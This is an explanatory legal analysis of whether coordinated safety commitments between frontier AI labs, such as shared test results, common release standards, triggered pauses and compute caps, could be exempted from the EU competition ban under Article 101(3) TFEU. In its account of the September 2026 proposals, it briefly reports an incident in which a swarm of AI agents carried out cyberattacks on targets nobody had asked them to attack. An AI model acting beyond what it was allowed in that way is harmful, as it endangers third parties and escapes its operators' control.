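# Could AI safety agreements between rival labs be exempted under Article 101(3) TFEU?

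## What does Article 101(3) exempt, and who has to prove it?

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is the EU's main rule on agreements between companies. Its first paragraph forbids agreements that restrict competition, its second makes them void, and its third lifts the ban for agreements that meet four conditions. The rule is usually applied to cartels, but its wording covers any coordination between independent companies, even for a good purpose. Proposals for joint safety commitments between frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, range from shared testing to a coordinated pause in development. Under most of these proposals, competitors would decide together something that each would otherwise decide alone. If such an agreement restricts competition, the labs would have to defend it under Article 101(3).

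Until December 2009 the same article carried the number 81, which is why older regulations and guidelines refer to Article 81(3).

### The prohibition

Article 101(1) applies to "undertakings", the EU term for any entity engaged in an economic activity. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) that legal form and financing make no difference, so a lab controlled by a non-profit foundation counts just as a listed company does. (These are the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines; "horizontal" means between competitors.) The ban does not require a signed contract. It also covers decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of running the risks of competing, and then act on that cooperation in the market.

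To be prohibited, an agreement must also be capable of affecting trade between member states, which is easy to show for companies that sell across the EU, and must have the restriction of competition as its "object or effect". The Treaty's first example of such an agreement is price fixing. Its second is agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", a description that fits a pause in AI development well.

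The phrase "object or effect" describes two separate ways an agreement can be unlawful. A restriction by object is an agreement that the law treats as harmful by its nature, so nobody has to prove a harmful effect. The standard examples are price fixing, limits on output and market sharing. The category is narrow, and an authority can put an agreement in it only if the agreement's content, aims, and economic and legal context show a sufficient degree of harm. A restriction by effect is unlawful only if someone shows that it harms competition in its market by appreciably worsening prices, output, quality, variety or innovation compared with what would have happened without the agreement.

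### The exemption and its four conditions

American courts often weigh an agreement's benefits when they decide whether it breaks antitrust law at all, a method called the rule of reason. EU law leaves this weighing to Article 101(3). Courts and competition authorities first decide whether the agreement restricts competition, and only then whether its advantages make up for the restriction. This order determines who has to prove the advantages.

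Any type of agreement can in principle be exempted. The leading recent authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), which concerned rules that made new football competitions between clubs subject to prior approval by FIFA and UEFA, the sport's world and European governing bodies. The Court held that even a restriction by object may be exempted if it meets all the conditions of Article 101(3). Such a restriction cannot be justified in any other way. The Court has accepted that some rules fall outside Article 101(1) altogether because they serve a legitimate public aim, but this exception does not cover restrictions by object.

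The most serious restrictions of competition rarely qualify for exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), its general guidance on the exemption, give the example of price fixing, which creates no objective benefit and moves money from buyers to sellers.

The four conditions, in the Treaty's order, are these:

1. Efficiency gain: the agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress, which means that it must bring an objective benefit such as lower cost or better quality.
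2. Fair share: consumers must receive enough of that benefit to make up for the harm that the restriction does them.
3. Indispensability: no less restrictive and realistic means would achieve the same benefit.
4. No elimination of competition: the agreement must not allow the parties to end competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The Treaty's first condition mentions only "goods", but the Commission applies it to services too. "Consumers" means all direct and indirect users of the product, so a bank that builds software on an AI model is a consumer. "Efficiency" does not include advantages to the parties themselves. If two companies lower their costs by agreeing to produce less, the Commission does not count the savings.

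In its guidelines, the Commission reverses the Treaty's order of the second and third conditions. It considers whether a restriction is indispensable before it considers whether consumers get a fair share of the benefit. An unnecessary restriction is unlawful anyway, so the Commission excludes it before weighing the remaining harm to consumers against the benefit.

In that weighing, the more an agreement restricts competition, the larger the benefit to consumers has to be. A very large benefit can therefore justify a severe restriction, but under the fourth condition it cannot justify eliminating competition. In its 2004 Guidelines, the European Commission puts protecting rivalry ahead of any efficiency gain because it sees rivalry as the source of efficiency and innovation in the longer run.

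An agreement is exempt only if it meets all four conditions, as the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in the football case, and an authority that finds one unmet need not examine the rest. An authority may not add a fifth condition, such as a requirement that the agreement suit the EU's industrial policy. Companies also cannot rely on the public interest as a separate ground, because other goals of the Treaty count only so far as they fit under one of the four conditions. FIFA and UEFA could point to open, merit-based competition and to solidarity payments within football. The Court called such objectives laudable but still required proof that they produced real efficiency gains large enough to offset the harm.

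An exemption lasts only as long as the facts that support it, so a material change in the market can bring an agreement back under the prohibition. But if the parties take a step that they cannot undo, such as abandoning a research project that nobody could revive, the Commission judges that step on the facts at the time they took it.

#### A tyre as an example

In the 2004 Guidelines, the European Commission imagines two companies that jointly develop a tyre built from separate cells. A puncture in one cell leaves the others intact, so the tyre does not collapse and the driver does not immediately need a spare. Both features are efficiency gains. In another example, cooperation between two manufacturers brings a much safer tyre to market three years early but gives them enough market power to raise prices by 5%. The Commission thinks earlier access to the safer tyre probably outweighs the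 price rise, so consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.

The other two conditions depend on facts not given in the example. The cooperation was not indispensable if either company could have built the tyre just as soon alone or under a simple licence from the other. Even if joint development was necessary, a clause fixing the price of the companies' ordinary tyres would fail, because nobody needs it to build the new tyre. The fourth condition depends on who else sells tyres. The agreement passes if there are several strong rivals in the market, but fails if the two companies are the only sellers of any size and the agreement ends the rivalry between them, however safe the tyre is.

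### Who proves what

Since May 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether Article 101(3) covers their agreement; before then they could notify it to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Under Article 1 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002), a restrictive agreement is lawful if it meets the four conditions and unlawful if it doesn't, with no official decision needed either way. Proof becomes an issue when the Commission, a member state's competition authority, or a private party in a national court challenges the agreement under Article 101.

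Article 2 of the regulation divides the burden of proof. The authority or claimant must prove that the agreement restricts competition. Once that is proved, the companies must prove that the agreement meets each of the four conditions. The authority or claimant therefore does not have to show that a safety agreement has no benefits. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, the companies lose.

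How heavy this burden is depends on the type of restriction found under Article 101(1). If the agreement restricts competition by effect, the challenger has to analyse the market and show likely harm, and the case may fail at that stage. If it restricts competition by object, the challenger doesn't have to show effects, so most of the evidence has to come from the companies.

Kalintiri, in *The Allocation of the Legal Burden of Proof in Article 101 TFEU*, describes this as a clear rule with not-so-clear implications. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the companies' arguments and evidence may be strong enough to require a convincing reply from the challenger. Without one, a court may conclude that the companies have discharged their burden. Benefits can also matter at the first step, before Article 101(3) is considered. The European Commission accepts in the 2023 Horizontal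 Guidelines that companies may point to pro-competitive effects to dispute that their agreement is a restriction by object. Those effects must be demonstrated, relevant, specific to the agreement and sufficiently significant. A lab with good evidence could therefore use it twice, first to dispute that the agreement is a restriction by object and later to claim the exemption. How strong the evidence must be is a separate question, and it is hard to answer when the benefit is the prevention of an accident.

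If an agreement may affect trade between member states but meets the conditions of Article 101(3), member states also cannot prohibit it under their national competition law.

### Block exemptions and guidelines

The exemption described so far is individual, meaning that companies defend one agreement on its own facts. The Commission can also exempt a whole category of agreements in advance by regulation, under powers the Council has given it. Such a block exemption rests on the presumption that agreements of a certain description satisfy all four conditions, so companies have to prove only that theirs fits the description. Two current block exemptions deal specifically with cooperation between competitors, one covering joint research and development and the other specialisation in production. The Commission has not adopted one for safety agreements, though the research and development exemption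 might cover some joint safety research.

An agreement under a block exemption carries much less legal risk than one assessed individually under Article 101(3). If the agreement has effects that the four conditions do not allow, the Commission can withdraw the benefit of the exemption. A national authority can do the same for its own territory if that territory is a distinct market. Withdrawal applies only to the future. It also reverses the burden of proof, since the authority must show both that the agreement restricts competition and that it fails Article 101(3). National courts can neither withdraw a block exemption nor extend it to agreements outside its terms.

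Guidelines have less force than regulations. The 2004 Guidelines set out the general method for applying Article 101(3), and the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines apply Article 101 to cooperation between competitors, with a chapter on sustainability agreements. The Commission undertakes to follow its own guidelines, and general principles of EU law prevent it from departing from them without a good reason. The guidelines do not bind national courts or national authorities, and the Court of Justice's interpretation of the Treaty prevails over them. The Commission also warns against using them as a checklist. A lab that followed them closely would therefore have a stronger defence in a Commission investigation than in a customer's lawsuit before a national court.

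### What companies risk

Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to fine each participating undertaking up to 10% of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. A parent company that exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary is part of the same undertaking, so Google DeepMind's ceiling would be based on the turnover of its parent, Alphabet, rather than its own sales. National authorities can impose fines under their own law. The Commission can also order the companies to end the agreement, and in urgent cases it can order interim measures before it finishes investigating. Any person or company with a legitimate interest may lodge a complaint, and this could include a start-up that a common release standard had kept out of the market.

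The European Commission is reviewing the regulation. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 (*Revision of Regulation 1/2003*) and planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). On that timetable, member states would agree on a new text in 2027 at the earliest, so the present rules govern any agreement that labs make now.

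Customers and competitors who suffer loss can claim damages in national courts, and the 10% ceiling does not limit those claims.

For a safety agreement, though, the worst consequence may be that Article 101(2) makes it void. Suppose three labs promise one another to pause training and one of them resumes. If the other two sue, the third can reply that the promise restricts competition and that no court may enforce it. The third lab would have to prove the restriction. The other two would then have to prove all four conditions before a national judge, while their competitor carried on training. A court strikes out only the unlawful clauses if the rest of the contract can stand without them, but removing the promise to pause would leave very little of a pause agreement.

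## Which safety commitments between AI labs would need the exemption?

A safety commitment needs the exemption only if labs have coordinated and their coordination restricts competition. Whether labs meet these two conditions became a practical question in September 2026, when the leaders of four frontier labs publicly backed slower development and four of their customers sued within a week.

### The September 2026 proposals

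On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to help build its own successors faster, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether the lab keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

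Only the coordination among labs raises a competition problem, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted the US government to mediate the labs' talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

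Three rivals replied the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Ninety minutes later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Altman also promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

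The labs differed on whether to wait for legal protection. Altman wrote two days later that OpenAI saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

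Congress seemed unlikely to help much. A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage from antitrust law, but it would not cover a slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption to collaborate.

A US waiver would not bind the European Commission or any European court. Amodei's essay does not mention Europe, as Constantin pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026). The Commission has no equivalent waiver to offer, since it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

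### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US ban on agreements in restraint of trade. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent a class of paid subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that no court had certified the class by 3 October.

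The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with the essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the executives knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent.

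They trace the coordination back to July 2026, when employees of several labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is weak evidence of an agreement between companies, because the signatories were more than 1,200 employees asking for US government support for an international effort. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

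The plaintiffs object that the labs decided together to slow down. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a lab slowing down by itself. Under EU law too, the joint decision is what could bring a slowdown under Article 101.

### When do public statements become an agreement?

The EU courts define an agreement as a concurrence of wills, meaning that at least two companies have expressed a joint intention to behave in a certain way on the market. The form is irrelevant, so an exchange of social media posts could be enough. But a policy that one company adopts alone is not an agreement, even if it affects others. In *Bayer* (2004), a drug maker had cut supplies to wholesalers to stop them exporting. The Court of Justice found no agreement, because the wholesalers had never accepted the policy and had tried to get round it.

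A concerted practice requires less than an agreement. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court held that each company must decide independently how to act on the market. It may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or are likely to do, but it may not have direct or indirect contact with them that is designed to influence their conduct or that reveals its own plans.

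Whether a public statement counts as such contact is less settled. In *Woodpulp* (1993), the Commission had accused pulp producers of signalling to one another by announcing their prices each quarter in advance. The Court held that the announcements did not by themselves make any producer more certain of what the others would do, and that parallel behaviour proves a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains it. But in 2016 the Commission accepted binding commitments from fourteen container shipping lines to change how they announced planned price increases, because it feared they were using the announcements to test each other's reactions. In its 2011 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, since replaced by the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, the Commission said that a genuinely public announcement is generally harmless unless it is an invitation to collude, but that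 rivals might reach an understanding by responding to one another in a series of announcements.

The events of 12 September have some of these features. Amodei proposed coordination to his competitors, and three of them welcomed the idea within nine hours. But nobody named a model, a date, a limit on computing power or the length of a delay. Hassabis learned nothing that day about when OpenAI would release its next model. Under *Woodpulp*, the posts alone would probably not be enough.

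OpenAI's promise on evaluators comes closer to an acceptance, because it matched a specific commitment. But even if the two labs did agree on that, the agreement wouldn't need the exemption, because letting evaluators into a lab's offices doesn't restrict competition.

The private talks that Lehane described carry more risk, and how much depends on what the labs told one another. In *Anic* (1999) the Court allowed authorities to presume that companies that coordinate with competitors and then stay in the market act on what they have learned, unless the companies prove otherwise. It held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that this presumption can apply after a single meeting. To avoid liability, a company that hears a rival's plans at such a meeting usually has to object openly or report the matter. So if an engineer mentions at a safety meeting that her lab will hold back its next model until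 January, the other labs there have a legal problem, even if they came to discuss something else.

A truly unilateral pause is outside Article 101, whatever the lab's size and even if it hopes others will follow. Anthropic describes its own recent measures as unilateral. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and called the company's voluntary actions first steps towards following them. If one lab slows down alone and a competitor responds by slowing down too, *Suiker Unie* allows this as intelligent adaptation.

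Labs have good reasons to want more than this, though. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would only change who is in front. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. A conditional promise like that is close to an offer. If a second lab published the same condition and both then stopped, an authority could reasonably call it an agreement. Felstead, writing about US law, adds that the features that make a pause work, such as duties to notify, verification and consequences for defectors, also prove that the agreement exists, and this is true in the EU too.

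### Four sample agreements

Proposed safety agreements differ so much that no single answer covers them all. Four invented ones mark out the range:

- Agreement A: the labs share the results of safety tests and reports of incidents, including those that concern unreleased models. Each lab decides for itself what to do with the information.
- Agreement B: the labs adopt a common safety standard and promise not to release a model that fails it. Any lab may be stricter than the standard.
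- Agreement C: if one lab's model fails an agreed test for dangerous capabilities, all the labs pause work on that model and on similar ones.
- Agreement D: the labs promise to stay below a fixed cap on the computing power used to train a model, or on the model's measured capability, whether or not any test has revealed a danger.

Agreement C follows a scheme that Alaga and Schuett (2023) set out in *Coordinated Pausing*. It has five steps:

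1. The labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other labs receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The labs investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise pauses. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause under certain conditions, or have a single auditor test everyone's models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth version, the law requires the tests and the pauses. Agreement C is the collective version. The voluntary version needs no exemption as long as each lab actually decides alone. The legal version doesn't need one either, because Article 101 does not apply to conduct that the law requires if it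 leaves companies no choice.

In the version with a single auditor, the labs could try to avoid the problem by each signing a contract with the auditor and none with their rivals. Felstead finds this more defensible under US law, though he notes that one lab's failed test would still suppress another lab's output. It would probably help less in the EU. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a consultancy that had knowingly helped to run a cartel had broken Article 101, even though it did not trade in the products concerned. An auditor that knowingly coordinated an unlawful pause would risk the same finding.

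Weighing the benefits of agreement C against its harm requires numbers, and the ones used here are invented. Suppose five labs with 90% of EU revenue from frontier models take part, a failed test triggers a six-month pause, and the pause costs EU buyers €20 billion. That sum covers the value they lose by getting better models later and any rise in prices.

### Sharing test results

Agreement A restricts competition least. A lab that learns a rival's model helped a tester design a pathogen can still compete, and the information may help it find the same fault in its own model. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts joint testing and information sharing among the forms of cooperation that could lower catastrophic risk but that labs may avoid for fear of antitrust law.

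A safety report on an unreleased model also contains commercial information, because it reveals that the model exists, roughly what it can do and perhaps how close it is to release. In *Banco BPN* (2024), which concerned Portuguese banks, the Court of Justice confirmed that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even when it is not part of a wider cartel. The information has to be confidential and strategic, such as a company's future intentions on prices. Launch dates and planned capabilities could well qualify in a market where labs compete mainly by releasing better models.

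Even if the labs avoid that, the exchange may restrict competition by effect. In *John Deere* (1998) the Court upheld the Commission's objection to a scheme in which tractor makers shared detailed sales data in the United Kingdom. The scheme involved no price agreement, but a few makers dominated the market, and the data let each of them see quickly what the others were doing. The market for frontier models is also concentrated, so detailed and frequent reports would be risky.

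OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been careful about this in their 2025 joint evaluation, which concentrated on models they had already released. An article in Lawfare suggests that they may have feared regulatory scrutiny if they included unreleased ones. Yet a test is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix the model. Agreement A therefore needs a way to share dangerous findings without revealing product plans. For example, an independent body could receive full reports and pass on only what other labs need to look for the same fault. With such a safeguard, agreement A probably does not restrict competition by object or by effect, and so needs no exemption.

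### A common standard for release

Industry standards are common and usually lawful. Under the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally falls outside Article 101(1) if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and everyone can access the standard on fair terms. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

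Agreement B deliberately fails one of those conditions by requiring labs to comply, because a release standard they could ignore would not keep dangerous models off the market. This requirement takes the agreement out of the Commission's safe category but doesn't make it unlawful, so its effects have to be assessed. The standard might delay new models, or impose testing costs that a large lab hardly notices and a start-up cannot afford.

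Part of the standard may have no effect, because EU law already requires the same thing. Constantin explains that since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents. Labs that only promised one another to obey those rules would give up no freedom, so the competition problem starts where their standard goes further than the law.

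Two changes could turn agreement B into a restriction by object. One would be for the labs to agree not to test more thoroughly than their common standard requires. Carmakers made a similar agreement about technology that cleans diesel exhaust, and in 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for it. Daimler also took part but escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and on how far a car should run on one filling, and had assured each other that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object because it limited technical development.

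The other danger is letting the founding labs decide who passes. In the football case *Super League*, FIFA and UEFA ran their own competitions and could also refuse to approve a rival one and punish the clubs and players that joined it. No transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria limited their discretion, and the Court of Justice held that rules of this kind restrict competition by object. A newcomer would have much the same complaint if five established labs judged its model case by case and in secret. Published criteria and independent testers would address most of that complaint.

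With those precautions, agreement B should be judged by its effects. Whether it needs the exemption then depends on how much it delays releases and whom it keeps out.

### A triggered pause and a fixed cap

Agreements C and D limit output, technical development and investment, so a challenger would start by calling both of them restrictions by object.

An agreement with a good public purpose can still be a restriction by object. The closest precedent is probably *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008). Ireland had more slaughterhouses than it needed, and a consultants' study had recommended closures. The ten main processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by 25%. The companies that stayed would compensate those that left, which would keep out of the market for two years. The Court of Justice found a restriction by object. It held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even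 if it also has legitimate aims, and that those aims count only under what is now Article 101(3).

The labs would have some answers to this for agreement C. The label depends partly on an agreement's content, and under this one the labs would all stay in the market, keep selling their existing models, and keep competing on price and service. A pause would begin only when a model failed a test, and would end once the danger was under control. A cartel restricts output to raise prices, whereas these labs would lose revenue during a pause and spend the time fixing the problem. They could add that no authority has ever condemned a safety pause, so there is no experience to show that such agreements are harmful by nature.

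The last of these arguments is weak. The Court held in *Lundbeck* (2021), a case about payments to keep cheaper medicines off the market, that an agreement can be a restriction by object even if the Commission has never condemned one of the same type.

The others are stronger, but they apply to only part of the agreement. A lab that stops work on a model that failed is doing what a careful company might do anyway. The other four labs also stop, though their models may not have failed any test. They stop because a competitor has had to, so that the competitor doesn't lose ground for having built a dangerous model. For the labs, this is the purpose of the scheme, because it lets them test honestly without falling behind their rivals, but a competition authority would see four companies that have promised not to overtake a fifth.

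Agreement C is probably a restriction by object. A narrower version, in which each lab could resume as soon as its own model passed the test, would be less likely to be one.

With the invented figures, agreement C would need the exemption whether it restricts competition by object or by effect. Labs with 90% of the market stop improving their products for half a year and buyers lose €20 billion, so a challenger should have little trouble showing an appreciable effect. The classification still matters, because a challenger who establishes a restriction by object needn't prove the €20 billion loss. Also, since *Super League*, restrictions by object can no longer escape Article 101(1) on public-interest grounds under the *Wouters* case law.

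Agreement D is an easier case. OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal in November 2026, suggesting that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A cap on capability limits the quality that frontier labs' customers pay for. A cap on computing power leaves more room for competition, because a lab could still get more out of the same computing power with better methods. But it is still an agreement not to invest, much like the Irish processors' agreement to cut capacity.

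Agreement D is almost certainly a restriction by object. It differs from agreement C mainly in what triggers the stop. Under C the labs can point to a failed test to explain why they stopped, whereas under D they stop at a number chosen in advance and have to defend that number. They might reply that nobody can test safely for some dangers once a model has them, so the limit has to come before the test. This may be a good argument, but it concerns benefits, so an authority would normally consider it under Article 101(3). Even a cap set far above what anyone can build today would still restrict competition, since the labs would have agreed not to compete beyond it.

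### Exempting a restriction by object

Even a restriction by object can be exempted, as *Super League* confirmed. The principle goes back to *Matra Hachette* (1994). Matra, which made the Renault Espace, then Europe's leading people carrier, challenged the Commission's decision to exempt a joint venture that Ford and Volkswagen had set up to build a people carrier in Portugal. The Court of First Instance (now the General Court) dismissed the challenge. It held that any anti-competitive practice can be exempted, whatever the extent of its effects, if it meets all the conditions.

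Few such restrictions have qualified. The most relevant to a pause are two agreements to reduce capacity, which the Commission exempted in 1984 for makers of synthetic fibres and in 1994 for Dutch brickmakers. Companies in both industries had more capacity than they could use, and closing the least efficient plants lowered the cost of production at the rest. Frontier labs are in nearly the opposite position, because a pause or a cap would hold back better models that customers are ready to buy.

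Ford and Volkswagen also had the advantage that their agreement put an additional car on the market. Labs that pause would instead have to rely on the prevention of harm as the benefit.

After the Court of Justice ruled on the object of the Irish beef processors' agreement, the question of whether it qualified for exemption went back to the Irish courts. The processors withdrew their claim in 2011, before the High Court could decide it.

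## What have legal scholars and competition officials concluded so far?

No court has yet decided whether a safety agreement between AI labs meets Article 101(3). The fullest analysis under EU law is Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021). Between them, they had represented companies such as Google and Nvidia in competition cases and researched catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge. They assumed that labs should obey competition law and that safety cooperation should succeed, and looked for ways to achieve both.

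### Fourteen forms of cooperation

Hua and Belfield examined fourteen proposals then under discussion among AI researchers.

| Form of cooperation | What the companies would do | Main competition concern |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause | Stop competing with a rival that is close to advanced AI, and help it | Rivals agree not to compete |
| Windfall Clause | Give away part of any profits above a very high threshold | Companies that agree to sign together may hold back sales to stay below the threshold |
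| Secure enclaves | Develop protected computing environments for AI | A joint standard may exclude other companies |
| Mutual monitoring | Inspect one another's development work | Rivals learn one another's research plans |
| Red-teaming | Attack one another's systems to find weaknesses | The attackers may reveal their own technology |
| Incident sharing | Report what went wrong in safety tests | Recent incidents may reveal future products |
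| Compute accounting | Disclose the computing power behind major projects | Rivals learn one another's main cost |
| "Heads-up" | Warn rivals before a publication or release | Rivals learn future plans and may agree on a delay |
| Seconding staff | Lend researchers to a rival | Secrets leak in daily work |
| Third-party auditing | Let an outside body check their systems | The auditor may carry secrets between labs |
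| Bias and safety bounties | Pay people who find faults | A rival who reports a fault may reveal its own methods |
| Standardised benchmarks | Measure safety with common tests | The standard may exclude other companies |
| Standardised audit trails | Keep logs in a common format | The standard may exclude other companies |
| Publication and release norms | Follow common rules on dangerous research and products | Rules that forbid release limit output |

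For agreements that involve inspection or shared information, they usually recommend that an independent body do the checking and pass on only aggregated or anonymised results. They expect direct monitoring by a competitor to meet the first condition of Article 101(3), because it should improve safety, but probably to fail the indispensability condition, because an outsider could do the same job. If only a rival has the necessary skills, they advise the labs to share no more information than the inspection requires and to bar any other use of that information.

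Agreement A, on shared testing, is clearly consistent with this advice. It is less clear whether agreement B, the common release standard, is too. Hua and Belfield saw little risk in voluntary guidance, but warned that norms forbidding a release altogether could be a restriction by object. They suggested milder options, such as publishing dangerous research in redacted form or sharing it only with a trusted circle. Agreement B is less severe than a permanent ban, because a lab can repair its model and then release it. Given their warning, though, agreement B is still riskier than a comparison with ordinary industry standards would suggest.

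The fourteen do not include a coordinated pause, which Alaga and Schuett proposed two years later. The "heads-up" is similar, because a lab that hears of a rival's dangerous model may agree with that rival to delay the release. Hua and Belfield thought this could be a restriction by object too. They were also unsure whether keeping AI away from criminals counts as an efficiency gain, since the 2004 Guidelines favour a narrow, economic reading of the first condition.

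### The Assist Clause

OpenAI published the Assist Clause in its Charter in April 2018. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In November 2025, Felstead still quoted the clause as part of the Charter.

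OpenAI's promise alone falls outside Article 101, but matching promises from its competitors might count as an agreement. Any infringement would begin when the labs reached their understanding, even if no lab ever came close to AGI.

Helping the leader could be a second infringement. Hua and Belfield analysed this help mainly as joint research and development, so they looked first at the block exemption for such agreements. Where the companies already compete, the exemption applies only if their combined market share is at most 25%. It also excludes agreements that limit output. Hua and Belfield doubted that it would apply, because a lab on the verge of AGI would probably have a large share of the existing market, and they turned to the four conditions of Article 101(3).

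#### The four conditions

They accepted that safer AI can be an efficiency gain. Cooperation would give consumers a more rigorously tested system, and the companies might avoid the cost of accidents and lawsuits. The Commission's guidelines at the time contained a loosely similar example of two engineering companies jointly developing a car part that reduced fuel consumption and emissions. The benefit the Commission weighed was the lower fuel consumption, which the car's buyer enjoys directly.

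The harder task is to show that the agreement causes the benefit. If one lab is good at finding faults and another at fixing them, it is fairly easy to explain why they make safer AI together. It is much harder to show that AI will be safer because the labs have stopped racing. That argument assumes that racing makes AI more dangerous, whereas competition law generally assumes that rivalry leads to better products, including safer ones. Hua and Belfield concluded that the labs would need evidence that racing harms safety. They suggested that the labs could instead rely on ordinary cost savings from the joint research.

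That alternative would not help agreement C, the triggered pause. Labs that pause together don't pool anything, and the Commission does not count money that companies save by producing less. The case for a pause therefore rests almost entirely on the argument about racing, which Hua and Belfield found hardest to prove.

On indispensability, they asked whether closer monitoring or auditing would make AI just as safe, in which case the labs would not need to stop competing. This objection is stronger now that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, because a challenger can ask why the labs did not wait to see whether evaluators were enough.

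Consumers receive a fair share only if users of the resulting AI are no worse off overall, even after any rise in prices or fall in output. Benefits in a different product market would not count.

The fourth condition produces what Hua and Belfield call a "catch-22". The more labs join, the more the agreement reduces racing and improves safety, but the closer it comes to eliminating competition and the less likely it is to be lawful. They recommended slowing the race considerably while leaving some viable competitors outside the agreement, and expected that some companies would refuse to join anyway.

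#### Their advice to the labs

They think it is safest for each lab to adopt and carry out an Assist Clause alone, without trying to persuade its rivals. If labs do coordinate, they should agree on the aim and let each company decide how to pursue it. Otherwise an authority might treat the original understanding and the later steps as a single continuous infringement, in which each company can be liable for what the others did.

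Labs that must cooperate should start early, because the closer a company is to building advanced AI by itself, the more competition is lost when it gives up. But the Assist Clause takes effect only when a rival is close to success, which is when this advice is hardest to follow. Agreement C has the same problem, since it takes effect only after someone has built a model dangerous enough to fail the test.

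Hua and Belfield also preferred that a lab move its researchers into safety work rather than close its AI programme. They advised labs to combine complementary skills and resources, because the savings are easier to measure than an improvement in safety. Labs could follow most of this advice when sharing tests under agreement A, but very little of it under the fixed cap in agreement D.

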